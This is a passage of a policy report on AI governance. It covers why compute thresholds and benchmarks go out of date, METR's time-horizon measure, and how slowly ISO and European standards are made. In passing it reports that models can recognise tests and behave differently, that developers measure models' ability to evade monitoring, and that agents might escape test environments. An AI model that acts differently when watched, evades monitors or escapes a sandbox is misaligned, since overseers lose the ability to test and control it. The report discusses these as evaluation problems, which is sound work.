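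Bommasani suggests learning from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that assesses climate science. Governments and organisations nominate experts, and a bureau selects authors, considering their expertise, region and discipline. The authors seek agreement by discussing the evidence repeatedly, without voting. Where they can't agree, they use standard terms for likelihood and record the alternative views. Outsiders review each report several times. A similar process for AI could establish which risks are well supported by evidence and which safeguards work. It would be less suited to deciding how much risk is acceptable, because the public has as good a claim to be heard on that question as scientists do.

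If two panels with no members in common ranked the risks in much the same order, that would be good evidence of consensus on risks. To show consensus on practices, assessors working separately from the same evidence about a model would have to recommend similar safeguards.

Researchers could test agreement on acceptable risk by showing people the evidence about an unnamed model and asking whether they would release it. They might use the earlier ransomware example, in which up to 17 per cent of novices could break into a small company's network with the model's help, and ask 100 people from rival companies, governments and small businesses for the highest success rate they would allow. If 90 answered between 9 and 11 per cent, a committee could set a limit. If half answered 10 per cent and half answered 20, they would disagree about whether to release this model, even if all 100 thought that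 developers should have thresholds. The researchers would have to repeat the exercise with new people, in case the first group was unusual.

Respondents can endorse a safeguard in a questionnaire without giving anything up, so the most convincing evidence of agreement would be what companies do. If several rivals held back profitable models after similar test results, and no law or shared investor had forced them to, it would be reasonable to conclude that they agreed on a limit.

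## Why fixed thresholds and tests go out of date

Even if rival companies agreed on a limit, they would have to define it by something an assessor can check, such as an amount of computation, a test score or a description of a dangerous ability. These are proxies for risk, and progress in AI can make them unreliable within a year or two. How quickly a measure goes out of date helps determine whether it belongs in a law or an ISO standard, or in a document that can be revised within weeks.

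### What happens to a compute threshold

The EU's compute threshold is 10^25 operations. California's is 10^26, the same as in a US executive order of October 2023. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, calculate that an Nvidia A100 chip performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week at full speed. At that rate, about 5,300 chips would reach the European threshold in ten weeks, and about 53,000 would reach the Californian one in the same time. Real training runs need more chips or more time, because chips rarely run at full speed.

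The trouble with a fixed number is that developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computation. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated how fast this happens. They put 179 models on a single scale of ability, using their scores on 38 benchmarks, which are standard tests for comparing models. They then assumed that a model's ability *C* depends on its training compute *F* as follows:

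*C* = *k* log *F* + *b*

Here *k* is how much a model gains from extra compute, and *b* is the quality of the training methods. Comparing larger and smaller models that Meta had trained with the same methods gave an average *k* of 0.168. Among the leading models, *b* rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed to reach a given level of ability therefore fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six, each year.

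Suppose training a model to have some dangerous ability takes 10^26 operations today. A year later, the same ability could take about 1.7 × 10^25 operations, below California's threshold but still above Europe's. After two years it would take about 2.8 × 10^24, below both thresholds.

Ho and colleagues call their estimate highly uncertain. Their value of *k* comes from only twelve models in three families. The yearly gain could range from nothing to fiftyfold, depending on the family. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives an older estimate of threefold. The table shows how much the rate matters.

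| Yearly gain in efficiency | Operations needed after one year | Operations needed after two years | Time until 10^25 is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 3.3 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 25 months |
| 6 times | 1.7 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^24 | 15 months |
| 50 times | 2.0 × 10^24 | 4.0 × 10^22 | 7 months |

Even at the slowest of these rates, the training compute needed for a given ability would fall from California's threshold to below Europe's in just over two years, which is less time than it takes to write many ISO standards.

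A leading developer has now provided some evidence of this. In December 2026 Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models released that year had used fewer than 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the frontier. The figure includes training after the main run, according to a clarification relayed by backslashN (2026) in *backslashN's Shortform*, though a reply there points out that the largest Claude models may have used more. The disclosure gives no rate of change, so it doesn't confirm the sixfold estimate, but it does mean that most of the year's Claude models fall outside California's definition of a frontier model. Anthropic still needs a safety framework if it has trained even one larger model, but the law would not require it to publish risk summaries for the smaller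 ones.

Falling hardware prices add to the problem. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that a dollar buys about 1.3 times as many operations each year. Suppose 10^26 operations now cost $100 million and produce a model with some dangerous ability. With both trends together, reaching that ability would cost about $13 million after one year and $1.6 million after two, while 10^26 operations would still cost $59 million after two years. A small company could therefore afford to build a model with that ability long before it could afford enough computation to cross the threshold.

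### Computation after the main training run

A developer first trains a language model to predict text (pre-training) and then improves it in other ways. In reinforcement learning, for example, the model attempts many problems and software rewards successful attempts.

Heim and Koessler recommended in 2024 that regulators count only the compute used in pre-training. Later training usually took about 1 per cent as much compute at the time, and customers repeat it so often that measuring it each time would be impractical. But they also cited estimates that improvements after pre-training can raise performance as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute. A model trained with 8 × 10^24 operations, below both thresholds, might then perform like one trained with between 4 × 10^25 and 1.6 × 10^26. California's law counts later training towards the total, and a recital of the EU's AI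 Act suggests doing the same. Counting it helps only a little when a small amount of later training adds a lot of ability.

In Kaplan's data on Claude, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same pre-training loss (the logarithm of perplexity), so they were about equally good at predicting text. Yet they scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal index of ability, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a better loss than its o3 model but scored 137 against o3's 149. Comparisons between the companies are rough because they measured loss on different texts and the index scores come from different test set-ups. Comparing the three Claude models with each other mostly avoids these problems.

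OpenAI's idea of a threshold based on perplexity has a problem, because ability can rise a good deal while perplexity stays the same. Perplexity may also be falling without a matching rise in ability. Radar Digital reports an estimate by METR that OpenAI's loss has fallen four to ten times faster since the start of 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025, while measures of ability have not sped up to match. Researchers don't yet agree on why. Kaplan also warns that limiting only pre-training would encourage developers to rely more on reinforcement learning, which may make models less safe. Anthropic would rather test the finished model's abilities and also measure how well it can evade monitoring and how much of the work on its successors it does.

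People can also use more computation while a model is in use, by letting it reason for longer or try again. Suppose a model has a 5 per cent chance of breaking into a network on each attempt. If the attempts are independent, it has a 92 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in 50. An attacker can easily tell which attempts worked, so the failed ones matter little. None of this computation counts towards a training threshold, and the developer may not know in advance how much of it a customer will buy.

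### Compute as a first filter

Heim and Koessler accept that compute is a crude measure of risk, but they want regulators to use it as an initial filter to decide which models deserve a closer look. They want regulators to choose safeguards only after testing the model itself.

Compute has practical advantages as a basis for thresholds. A developer can estimate it before training begins, when there is no model to test. It is easy to calculate, and the company that rents out the chips can check the figure without seeing the developer's code. Training with more compute also costs more, so a threshold mostly spares small companies. A developer that used less compute to stay below the threshold would, other things being equal, get a weaker model.

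Rising efficiency causes filters to miss harmful models, which is a more serious error than including harmless ones. Closer testing will clear the harmless models, but the missed ones may never be examined again.

Lowering the threshold each year to match would create the opposite problem. If the EU divided its threshold by six every year, it would fall to 2.8 × 10^23 after two years, slightly less compute than OpenAI used for GPT-3, a 2020 model that is weak by today's standards. A hobby project or a university model built with older methods could then face the same duties as a frontier model. Heim and Koessler also give reasons to raise a threshold over time, for example if researchers learn that models of a certain size are fairly harmless or if society gets better at defending itself. So it isn't obvious which way the threshold should move.

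Another option is "effective compute", which adjusts the number of operations for the quality of the training methods. It tracks risk better than raw compute, but regulators would have to agree on the adjustment. If the multiplier is anywhere in Ho and colleagues' range of one to fifty, a model trained with 10^25 operations a year after the baseline could count as anything from 10^25 to 5 × 10^26, and a developer and a regulator could in good faith choose figures at opposite ends.

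Compute thresholds remain useful for finding companies with enough chips to be worth examining. A regulator could then examine all of such a company's leading models, including those below the threshold. The thresholds are less useful for governments that hope to find every dangerous project by monitoring large data centres. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* notes that such monitoring has to cover more and more hardware as efficiency improves, and backslashN thinks some of these plans may already be in trouble.

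### Tests that become too easy

Testing the model directly avoids the need to infer its abilities from its size, but tests go out of date too. A test is saturated when the best models score so close to the maximum that it can no longer tell them apart. Ho and colleagues write that most benchmarks reach this point within years or even months. In their statistical model, a score depends on the gap between the model's ability *C* and the test's difficulty *D*:

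score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*α*(*C* − *D*)))

The number *α* describes how sharply scores rise as models improve. Suppose *α*(*C* − *D*) starts at −2 and goes up by 2 every year. The score would be 12 per cent at first, then 50, 88, 98 and 99.8. The model improves by the same amount each year, but the yearly gain in its score shrinks from 38 points to less than 2. Someone who looked only at the last two scores might think progress had stopped.

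Scores on a fixed test can climb quickly. *Humanity's Last Exam*, by Phan and colleagues, introduced a test of very hard questions from many academic disciplines in January 2025, when the best model scored 8 per cent on the full set. In November 2026 Anthropic reported a score of 74.2 per cent for Claude Fable 5.2 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. Claude Fable 5.2 was allowed to use tools, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable, but models' scores have moved through most of the test's range in 22 months. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes even faster progress on a test of reproducing research results, where models went from about 20 per cent to saturation in 15 months.

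Saturation matters more for safety than for ranking products. A low score on a test of dangerous ability gives some reassurance, but a perfect score shows only that the model can do the tasks in the test, which may be much easier than a real attack. The developer then can't tell whether the model is barely over its threshold or far beyond it.

An index that combines many benchmarks goes out of date more slowly than a single test. The research group Epoch AI's Epoch Capabilities Index, which uses Ho and colleagues' method, can add harder tests as they appear, but someone still has to write them. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a summary of how Anthropic applied the method to its Claude Mythos Preview model, notes that most of the benchmarks were too easy for the model, which made its score less certain. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that the intervals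 on such an index come from modelling assumptions, so a ten-point rise may not mean the same thing at different places on the scale.

In 2024, a committee that tried to forecast progress and set a difficult enough test in advance would have failed badly. Ho and colleagues found that leading models gained 0.35 units of ability a year until about April 2024 and 0.69 a year after that. Projecting the old rate forward for two years would have underestimated progress by about 0.67 units if the new rate held, which is more than the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. In *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), Epoch AI found strong signs of acceleration on three of the four measures it examined and attributed the change to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The forum post on units suggests that a shared flaw in the measures could explain some of the acceleration.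 Either way, waiting a few years to choose the test wouldn't have made it last longer.

### Leaked questions and faulty marking

A score can also be misleading before a test is saturated. Contamination occurs when a test's questions or answers get into a model's training data, so the model can reproduce an answer instead of working it out. Suppose a model can solve 60 per cent of new problems of a certain kind, but 20 of the 100 problems in a test were in its training data, along with their answers. If it reproduces those 20 answers and solves 60 per cent of the other 80 problems, it will score 68 instead of 60.

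Faulty marking usually has the opposite effect. If a test's answer checker wrongly rejects one correct solution in ten, a perfect model will score 90 per cent, and people may wrongly conclude that the model still has weaknesses.

In February 2026 OpenAI announced that SWE-bench Verified, a widely used test of fixing faults in real software, had lost its value. OpenAI said that models had seen some of the problems in training and that many of the checks it audited rejected correct solutions, as Epoch AI recounts in *SWE-bench Verified*. The test was called "Verified" because people had already reviewed its problems once, so a careful review at the start is not enough.

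Contamination, which happens when a model trains on a test's questions, is a more serious problem for some tests than others. On a test of hacking ability, it makes a model look more dangerous than it is, and the developer may add unnecessary safeguards. On a test of refusing criminal requests, it makes the model look safer than it is, because a model that has learned to refuse the 500 requests in a published test may still answer others. A standard that names a public test gives every developer a reason to train on similar questions, even if nobody sets out to cheat. Keeping the questions secret would help, but then outsiders couldn't check their quality.

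### Measuring how long a task a model can finish

METR tried to create a measure that would saturate less quickly, the "time horizon". *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) defines it as the time humans typically take for tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. A model with a two-hour horizon has an even chance of completing a task that would take a skilled person two hours, however long the model itself takes.

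METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how METR measures a model's time horizon. METR pays professionals to do each task and records how long their successful attempts take. It then has the model attempt each task six times, checks the runs for cheating, and fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the human time. The time horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50 per cent. Most of the tasks involve software, machine learning or cybersecurity, and a computer can mark them.

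In March 2025 METR put the time horizon of the best models at about an hour. In January 2026 it enlarged its set of tasks from 170 to 228, and raised the number that take people at least eight hours from 14 to 31 (METR, 2026). In early April the journalist Timothy Lee warned in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026) that METR's chart might soon be obsolete. Five weeks later, just over three months after enlarging the set, METR added Claude Mythos Preview to the chart with a horizon of at least 16 hours and a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

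METR then had to write harder tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) used these tasks and reported in November that public models had reached horizons of up to 27 hours and horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, horizons grow tenfold in a year. If a regulator set a threshold at eight times the current best, a model would cross it in less than eleven months.

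The tests also take more work to make as models improve. If horizons do grow tenfold, METR will need tasks that take a skilled person about 270 hours, or nearly seven working weeks. Having three people attempt each of thirty such tasks would take 24,300 hours of skilled work. A committee would have to start planning the tasks before it knew whether models would reach that level on schedule.

Time horizons are also an unreliable basis for an exact legal limit. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data, allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A horizon measured at 27 hours could therefore be anywhere between 12 and 62 hours. If the law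 required extra safeguards at 24 hours, a developer and a regulator could disagree about whether the model had reached the limit, and both could defend their position.

Equal steps on METR's time-horizon scale also don't represent equal increases in difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes are all about equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A committee that spaced its safety levels evenly along METR's chart would have put some of them much too close together.

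Time horizons can overstate ability as well, because they mostly cover tasks that a computer can mark. METR's November update included tasks that need more judgement. In one, models designed new evaluations for METR's staff, who found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Epoch AI gave six models tasks from its own work, and none met its standard for employees, including the two at the top of its index, as Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*. Tasks that a computer can mark are probably the better guide to dangers like hacking, where an attacker can tell at once whether something worked, but they may exaggerate the danger from automated AI research, which depends partly on choosing what to study.

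### Abilities that a test does not find

If a model writes working ransomware during a test, it has that ability, but a model that fails the test may have it too. The tester may have worded the request badly, given the model too little time or left out a tool that a criminal would use.

If a model fails to break into a test network 100 times in a row, its true success rate could still be as high as about 3 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent level of confidence. Criminals who made 1,000 attempts at that rate would succeed about 30 times. Testers could lower that limit by running more trials, but only for that network and that method of attack, and the trials would not show what a better method could achieve. Models can also sometimes recognise that they are being tested and behave differently.

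People may also change a model after it has been tested. A customer can connect it to a web browser, give it a store of notes to work from, run twenty copies as a team or train it further. One estimate suggests that such changes can improve a model as much as multiplying its training compute by 5 to 20, so it could become much more capable after a test that found nothing of concern. The developer may not know about these changes, and if the weights are public it has no way to find out.

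Most of these limits were known before AI agents were in wide use, when models mainly answered questions. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Under the radar* found in 2024 that developers could game benchmarks by training on the test data, and that small changes to a model could alter its behaviour unpredictably. More can go wrong in a test of an agent, because the result also depends on the agent's software, its permissions and how long the tester lets it run.

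It is therefore better to treat a negative test result as a finding about a particular set-up that will go out of date. METR's evaluations usually take at least one or two weeks, so a few leading developers could repeat one after each major update, but repeating one for each customer's version would be impractical.

### Why capability thresholds last longer

A capability threshold describes what a model can do, without specifying its size or a particular test. If a developer wrote in 2024 that it would add safeguards once a model could help a novice write working ransomware, that threshold would still describe the same danger today. It would apply equally to a model trained with 10^24 operations and one trained with 10^27, and the developer could replace every test for that capability without changing the threshold.

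Someone has to decide whether each new model has crossed a threshold. The Frontier Model Forum describes one method, which is to compare how well novices do with and without the model. Such trials are slow. If one took four months and the developer released a new model every two months, each result would describe a model two versions old. The tester would also have to decide how big a rise in performance counts as "meaningful", a word that developers interpret differently.

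These judgements get harder as models approach a threshold and begin to pass all the quick tests. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, Mowshowitz reviewed Anthropic's assessment of a model released in early 2026, and agreed with the safety level the company had chosen but thought that its process was breaking down and was not on track to give reliable answers for the next generation. This is one commentator's opinion of one company, but the difficulty is general. Competent assessors can disagree about a model that passes every easy test, whereas almost all of them would place a model that fails every one below the threshold.

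Capability thresholds also go out of date, though more slowly. If most small companies kept reliable backups, the same ransomware would do less damage, and a threshold meant to mark a serious danger might mark only a minor one. A dangerous ability that nobody had thought of would be missing from the list of thresholds. Even when the danger is familiar, a threshold's wording can need revision, as the wording of Anthropic's threshold for biological weapons did.

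### Definitions that have held up

The American steamboat law of 1852 offers a good model for a definition that lasts. It set a boiler's test pressure at one and a half times its working pressure. As typical working pressures rose from 30 to 80 pounds per square inch by 1890, the required test pressure would have risen from 45 pounds to 120 without an amendment. If the law had fixed the test at 45 pounds, inspectors in 1890 would have been approving typical boilers after testing them at little more than half their working pressure.

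The EU's Code of Practice ties testers' effort to the skill of the criminals they are worried about, so the test has to become more demanding as criminals get better tools. But nobody can measure that skill directly, so two testers could follow the Code's rule and put in very different amounts of effort.

METR has kept the same definition of its time horizon since March 2025, although it has had to add to the tasks used to measure it twice. A standard could likewise define the quantity to measure and leave the list of tasks to a group that can replace it quickly. Roberts and Ziosi propose a similar division of labour between formal standards bodies and consortia, and METR's experience suggests that it can work for at least a year and a half. The group may need to replace tasks within months, since one of METR's sets became inadequate at the top end in about a hundred days.

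Definitions based on harm should last longest. California's figures for deaths, injuries and property damage don't refer to any technology, so they would mean much the same in twenty years, apart from inflation. They are also the hardest to apply before a release, because someone has to predict the harm from what the model can do. A compute threshold is easier to apply because a developer can calculate the number of operations before training starts, but that number may be a poor measure of the danger by the time the law takes effect.

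## How long standards take and how they can be kept current

The experts Roberts and Ziosi interviewed said an ISO standard takes 18 to 36 months. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from ITU, the UN agency for telecommunications, takes the same range from their study, so it isn't independent evidence. The standards bodies' procedures show more clearly where the time goes, because they set the length of every vote and a time limit for most of the work between votes.

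### The stages of an ISO/IEC standard

ISO/IEC (2026) is the first rulebook that the two organisations fully share, and it took effect in October 2026. Suppose a committee wants a standard for testing how well a language model can break into computer networks. It would go through these stages:

| Stage | What happens | Vote or comment period | Time allowed for other steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposal | The committee's full members vote on whether to start | 12 weeks, or 8 if the committee's chair agrees | 6 weeks to report the result |
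| Preparatory | Experts write a working draft | None | No fixed limit |
| Committee | National members comment on one or more drafts | 8 to 16 weeks per draft | 4 weeks to compile comments, 16 to submit the agreed text |
| Enquiry | All national standards bodies vote and comment | 12 weeks | 16 weeks to prepare the final text |
| Approval | All national bodies vote on the final text | 6 weeks | 12 weeks to circulate it |
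| Publication | Staff correct errors and publish | None | 6 weeks |

With a 12-week proposal vote and a single committee draft, the votes and comment periods take 38 weeks. The other steps are allowed up to 60 more weeks, for a maximum of nearly 23 months, not counting the time to write the first draft. A year of writing would bring that to almost three years. To finish in 18 months, a committee has to write quickly and use much less than the time allowed between votes.

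The committee can't make technical changes once the final text has gone out for approval. Circulating, voting on and publishing the text can take 24 weeks, so the technical content may be more than five months old when the standard comes out. The committee doesn't consider comments from the last vote until the next review.

ISO and IEC cancel a project that has not reached the approval stage after 36 months, though a full standard can get one extension of up to a year. The limit excludes an optional preliminary study, which can last 24 months, and any time spent checking whether different laboratories get the same results from a test. Such checks are among the best evidence that an AI test is sound, but they could make a test take longer to standardize than the official figures suggest.

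Strict deadlines have drawbacks too. In ISO27001security's *Updated ISO/IEC Directives*, a long-standing member of an ISO/IEC security committee warns that they may produce less polished standards, and that a country that dislikes a project could raise side issues until the project runs out of time. This is one member's prediction, written before the rules took effect, but deadlines do give opponents a reason to stall.

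### Faster routes

A committee can save time by leaving out a stage or by choosing a document that needs fewer votes.

| Route | Votes it needs | Scrutiny it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Skip the committee stage | Proposal, enquiry and usually approval | Comments from national members on an earlier draft |
| Technical Specification | Proposal, then an eight-week vote needing two-thirds of the full members who vote | A vote by all national bodies |
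| Publicly Available Specification | An eight-week vote needing a simple majority of the full members who vote | A vote by all national bodies, and the two-thirds requirement |
| Adopt an outside organisation's document | A four-week vote to begin, then a 12-week enquiry | The chance to change the text before publication |

*Opplæringstrinn II*, training notes from Norway's national standards body, Standard Norge, gives nine months as the shortest time for developing a full standard, apparently under earlier rules. To take this route, the proposer needs a draft good enough to go straight to the enquiry stage.

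Adopting an outside document can be quicker still. If MLCommons had a finished test of hacking ability, it could apply to become a recognised submitter, which requires an eight-week vote. The two votes on the document would take 16 weeks in total, and publication up to six more. The process would therefore take up to 30 weeks, not counting administrative steps or the time MLCommons spent writing the test.

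National bodies could still reject the document but not improve it. If the enquiry revealed a fault that needed immediate correction, the quick process would end, so delegates who wanted the test published soon would have a reason to call a fault minor. Other technical comments would wait for a future revision, which would have to go through adoption again if MLCommons wrote it.

### What 18 months means at the current pace

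METR estimates that the length of task AI models can complete is doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, it would increase 32-fold in 18 months and 1,024-fold in 36 months.

The best public models can now complete tasks that take a skilled person up to 27 hours. If the trend held, a standards committee that started today and took 18 months would publish when models could do 864-hour tasks, about five months of full-time work. If it took 36 months, models could do tasks of about 27,600 hours, or nearly 14 working years.

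In March 2025 METR estimated that the length of tasks AI agents can complete was doubling about every seven months. At that rate, it would increase sixfold in 18 months and 35-fold in 36, though nobody knows whether the trend will last that long. Even a sixfold increase could make a fixed list of test tasks too easy before the standard was published.

A thousandfold increase in task length doesn't mean that models become a thousand times as dangerous, and some parts of a standard can remain useful. A requirement to decide the passing mark before running a test would make as much sense in 2029 as it does now, though a list of twenty named hacking exercises would probably be less useful by then.

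Some process requirements would also fail as models take on longer tasks. Suppose a standard requires a developer to have a person read the full record of every test run, and that person can check ten hours' worth of work in an hour. A 27-hour task would take less than three hours to check, but an 864-hour task would take more than two working weeks. The basic steps of risk management do last, as those who want to standardise it now argue, but a committee has to word them without assuming how much of a model's work a person can check.

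### The late European standards

In May 2023, the European Commission asked CEN and CENELEC to produce standards on high-risk AI systems by April 2025. The AI Act was not published until July 2024, so the drafters worked without the final text of the law for the first 14 months. They missed the April deadline. The Commission updated its request in June 2025 and moved the deadline to August, but the drafters missed that one too, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026.

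In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC (2025) announced exceptional measures to have the standards ready by the last quarter of 2026. A small group of experts already involved in the work would finish six of the most delayed drafts. If the enquiry on a draft went well, the bodies would skip the final vote and hold comments from the enquiry for the next version.

The duties for many high-risk systems were due to start on 2 August 2026, and companies would have had no European standards to show them how to comply. On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the duties. Niestadt (2026), in *Digital Omnibus on AI*, lists the late standards among the problems that had delayed the law's application. The European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) records a June vote of 423 to 57, with 174 abstentions, in favour of the amended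 proposal. The Official Journal of the European Union (2026) published the new law on 24 July, nine days before the duties would have begun. The duties now start in December 2027 for systems such as recruitment software and in August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

The first of the standards came out that summer. CEN and CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes it as setting quality management system requirements for companies in any sector that provide AI systems. It is a process standard, so it was probably one of the easier ones to agree on. The Commission cited it in the Official Journal on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act*. Citation gives a standard its presumption of conformity, and it came 41 months after the original request.

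In late October the other standards were still in development. CEN and CENELEC's own target for them is the end of December 2026.

This delay is good evidence about European procedures but only indirect evidence about foundation models, because the request concerned high-risk systems. By October 2026 the Commission had not asked for any standards for general-purpose models. It pointed developers to the Code of Practice instead.

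*Unlocking Europe's Prosperity*, by CEN and CENELEC, quotes a Commission estimate that standards of this kind took 6.1 years on average in 2024. The Commission took 1.7 years to prepare and adopt the request, drafting took 3.1 years (4.4 if the text was based on ISO/IEC work), and submission and citation took another 1.2. At that average, if the Commission began preparing a request for foundation models in December 2026, it would cite the first standard around January 2033.

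The two bodies published these figures to answer a claim that standards take eight years, and they stress that the Commission is responsible for about half of the delay. They also blame the checks by the Commission's consultants during drafting, since European standards without those checks take 2.6 or 2.7 years to draft. The comparison supports their view somewhat, but standards with legal consequences may also take longer because people argue about them more.

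In October 2026 the Commission proposed reforms that it expects to cut the average time to set a standard from six years to four, according to The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026). The reforms would set clearer deadlines and make more use of specifications from outside the official bodies, but Parliament and the Council still have to agree. At METR's current rate, task length would grow about 10,000-fold in four years, so writing fixed test tasks into a European standard would not be sensible even if the reforms succeeded.

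### The Code of Practice and NIST's zero drafts

The EU's Code of Practice took a little over nine months to write. The AI Office held the opening meeting on 30 September 2024, with nearly 1,000 participants, and published the final text on 10 July 2025 after three drafts. Publication came about ten weeks after the legal deadline, a short delay compared with those for other European AI rules.

The Code was quicker mainly because independent chairs wrote the text and decided which comments to accept, without needing approval from national standards bodies. The task was also easier in one respect, because the safety chapter applies to a handful of developers, while the high-risk standards have to suit thousands of companies. The tradeoff is that the Code lacks the legal effect of a formal standard.

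The US standards agency NIST is trying to speed up standard-setting by doing some of the work before the formal process begins. Under a pilot project announced in March 2025, its staff gather comments on a subject, write a "zero draft" and offer it to a standards body as a starting text. The subjects include AI testing and the documentation of models and data. NIST published an outline of the testing draft in July 2025.

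A zero draft can shorten the preparatory stage but not the voting that follows. Even a perfect draft would face 38 weeks of votes and comments at ISO and IEC, or 30 if the committee stage were skipped and the usual approval vote kept. In the ISO27001security post, a committee member expects a mature starting draft to prevent some vague and contentious projects, but warns that demanding one may discourage work on subjects whose aims are still unclear, which include much of frontier AI. Whoever writes the starting text also influences what everyone else argues about, and some countries may distrust a draft from an American agency.

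### Replaceable tests

A standards body can put lasting duties in one document and the tests for meeting them in an annex or separate list that a smaller group can replace. Internet engineers have used this approach for decades. TLS, the protocol that encrypts traffic between a browser and a website, lets the two sides choose an encryption method, called a cipher, from a list. The Internet Engineering Task Force can add or forbid a cipher without rewriting the protocol.

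In March 2013 researchers announced serious attacks on RC4, a cipher then in wide use. In February 2015 the Internet Engineering Task Force prohibited its use in TLS with a document a few pages long, leaving the main 2008 version of the protocol otherwise in force. The change took nearly two years, which would be too slow for an AI test, but a new version of the whole protocol took about four.

The list of ciphers also caused a problem, because adding good ciphers did not remove the bad ones. American export rules had once required weak encryption in software sold abroad, and many servers still accepted it in 2015. Researchers showed that an attacker could make a browser and a server use it even though both supported something better. An AI standard could fail in a similar way if it let developers choose an old test that made their models look safe, so each test on the list needs an expiry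 date.

ISO and IEC have procedures for documents that change often. A committee can ask for a maintenance agency, or keep the standard as a database and change individual entries. A database change takes about 28 weeks if each step takes its usual or maximum time, including eight weeks for comments and six for a vote. The length of tasks that models can complete would grow about 3.5-fold in that time, compared with 32-fold over 18 months. But the database procedure was designed for structured data and may not suit a set of hacking exercises with its own software.

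Under European law, the Commission must also cite a new edition of a standard before that edition gives a presumption of conformity, and citation still took 0.7 years on average in 2026. At that pace, a body that replaced its tests every six months would publish each new edition before the Commission had cited the previous one, unless the tests were in a separate document.

### Reviews, triggers and expiry dates

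Under the ISO/IEC rules, a committee gives each document a "stability date" and has to review the document before then. The date can be up to five years away for a first edition, and up to 12 years away each time the committee confirms the document unchanged. The committee could choose a shorter period, such as one year for a test of hacking ability. A review doesn't update the document, because any revision requires a new project, which can take another three years. A committee may also confirm a weak document because nobody has time to rewrite it.

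An incident can trigger a faster response. In January 2024 a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737 MAX 9 in flight. The next day the American aviation regulator issued an emergency order grounding similar aircraft until airlines had inspected them, without first having to rewrite the certification standard. For AI, the trigger could be an agent escaping from a test environment or a model completing every task in a test.

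ISO and IEC have no equivalent of an emergency order, which would have to come from a regulator or from a body with different rules. A committee can start a revision at any time, but the revision goes through the usual stages. The committee's experts can answer a request for clarification within four weeks, but the answer can't change a requirement. A correction can fix an error in the original text but can't update information that has become outdated.

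Triggers also depend on someone reporting the event, and California's SB 53 doesn't require reports of many near misses. Nor do triggers help much with harms that build up slowly.

Expiry dates put pressure on a committee to act. ISO and IEC give a Publicly Available Specification at most six years, after which the committee has to convert it into another kind of document or withdraw it. Six years is far too long for most AI tests, but if the period is much shorter, a test may expire before anyone has agreed on its replacement. When the European standards were late, legislators postponed the duties that depended on them. They might do the same when a test expires, and the public would then lose the protection of the duty as well as the test.

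### Delegated powers and "state of the art"

Some laws let officials update a numerical threshold without passing a new law. The EU's AI Act allows the Commission to adjust the Act's compute threshold of 10^25 operations as technology develops. Parliament and the Council then have three months to object, and can extend that by another three. By comparison, the law that postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems took eight months from proposal to publication, even though legislators were in a hurry.

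The delegated power can keep the threshold current only if the Commission uses it. The threshold is still the number that legislators wrote into the Act in 2024, although the compute needed for a given level of ability may have fallen about sixfold a year since then. The Commission may hesitate to change it because experts disagree about whether to raise or lower it, or because companies lobby against a change. Requiring the Commission to publish its reasons every year for changing the threshold or leaving it alone would at least make any inaction public.

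A "state of the art" clause avoids the need for amendments. The EU's data protection law, for example, requires companies to take the state of the art into account when they choose security measures, so regulators can expect better encryption today than when the law took effect in 2018.

The EU's Code of Practice uses similar wording for AI tests, where experts don't yet agree on the best methods. A developer may not learn that its test was inadequate until a regulator or court says so years later. A government institute could reduce this uncertainty by publishing a dated list of the methods it currently considers adequate, but someone would have to keep that list current too.

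### Speed and participation

Many of the faster methods consult fewer people. CEN and CENELEC say that their AI committee has had the widest participation in European AI standardisation so far, with members from industry, universities and civil society. They then gave the most delayed drafts to a small group. Other members could still comment on the results, and each draft had to go to public enquiry. But under the October 2025 measures, a fault found during a successful enquiry might not be fixed until the next edition.

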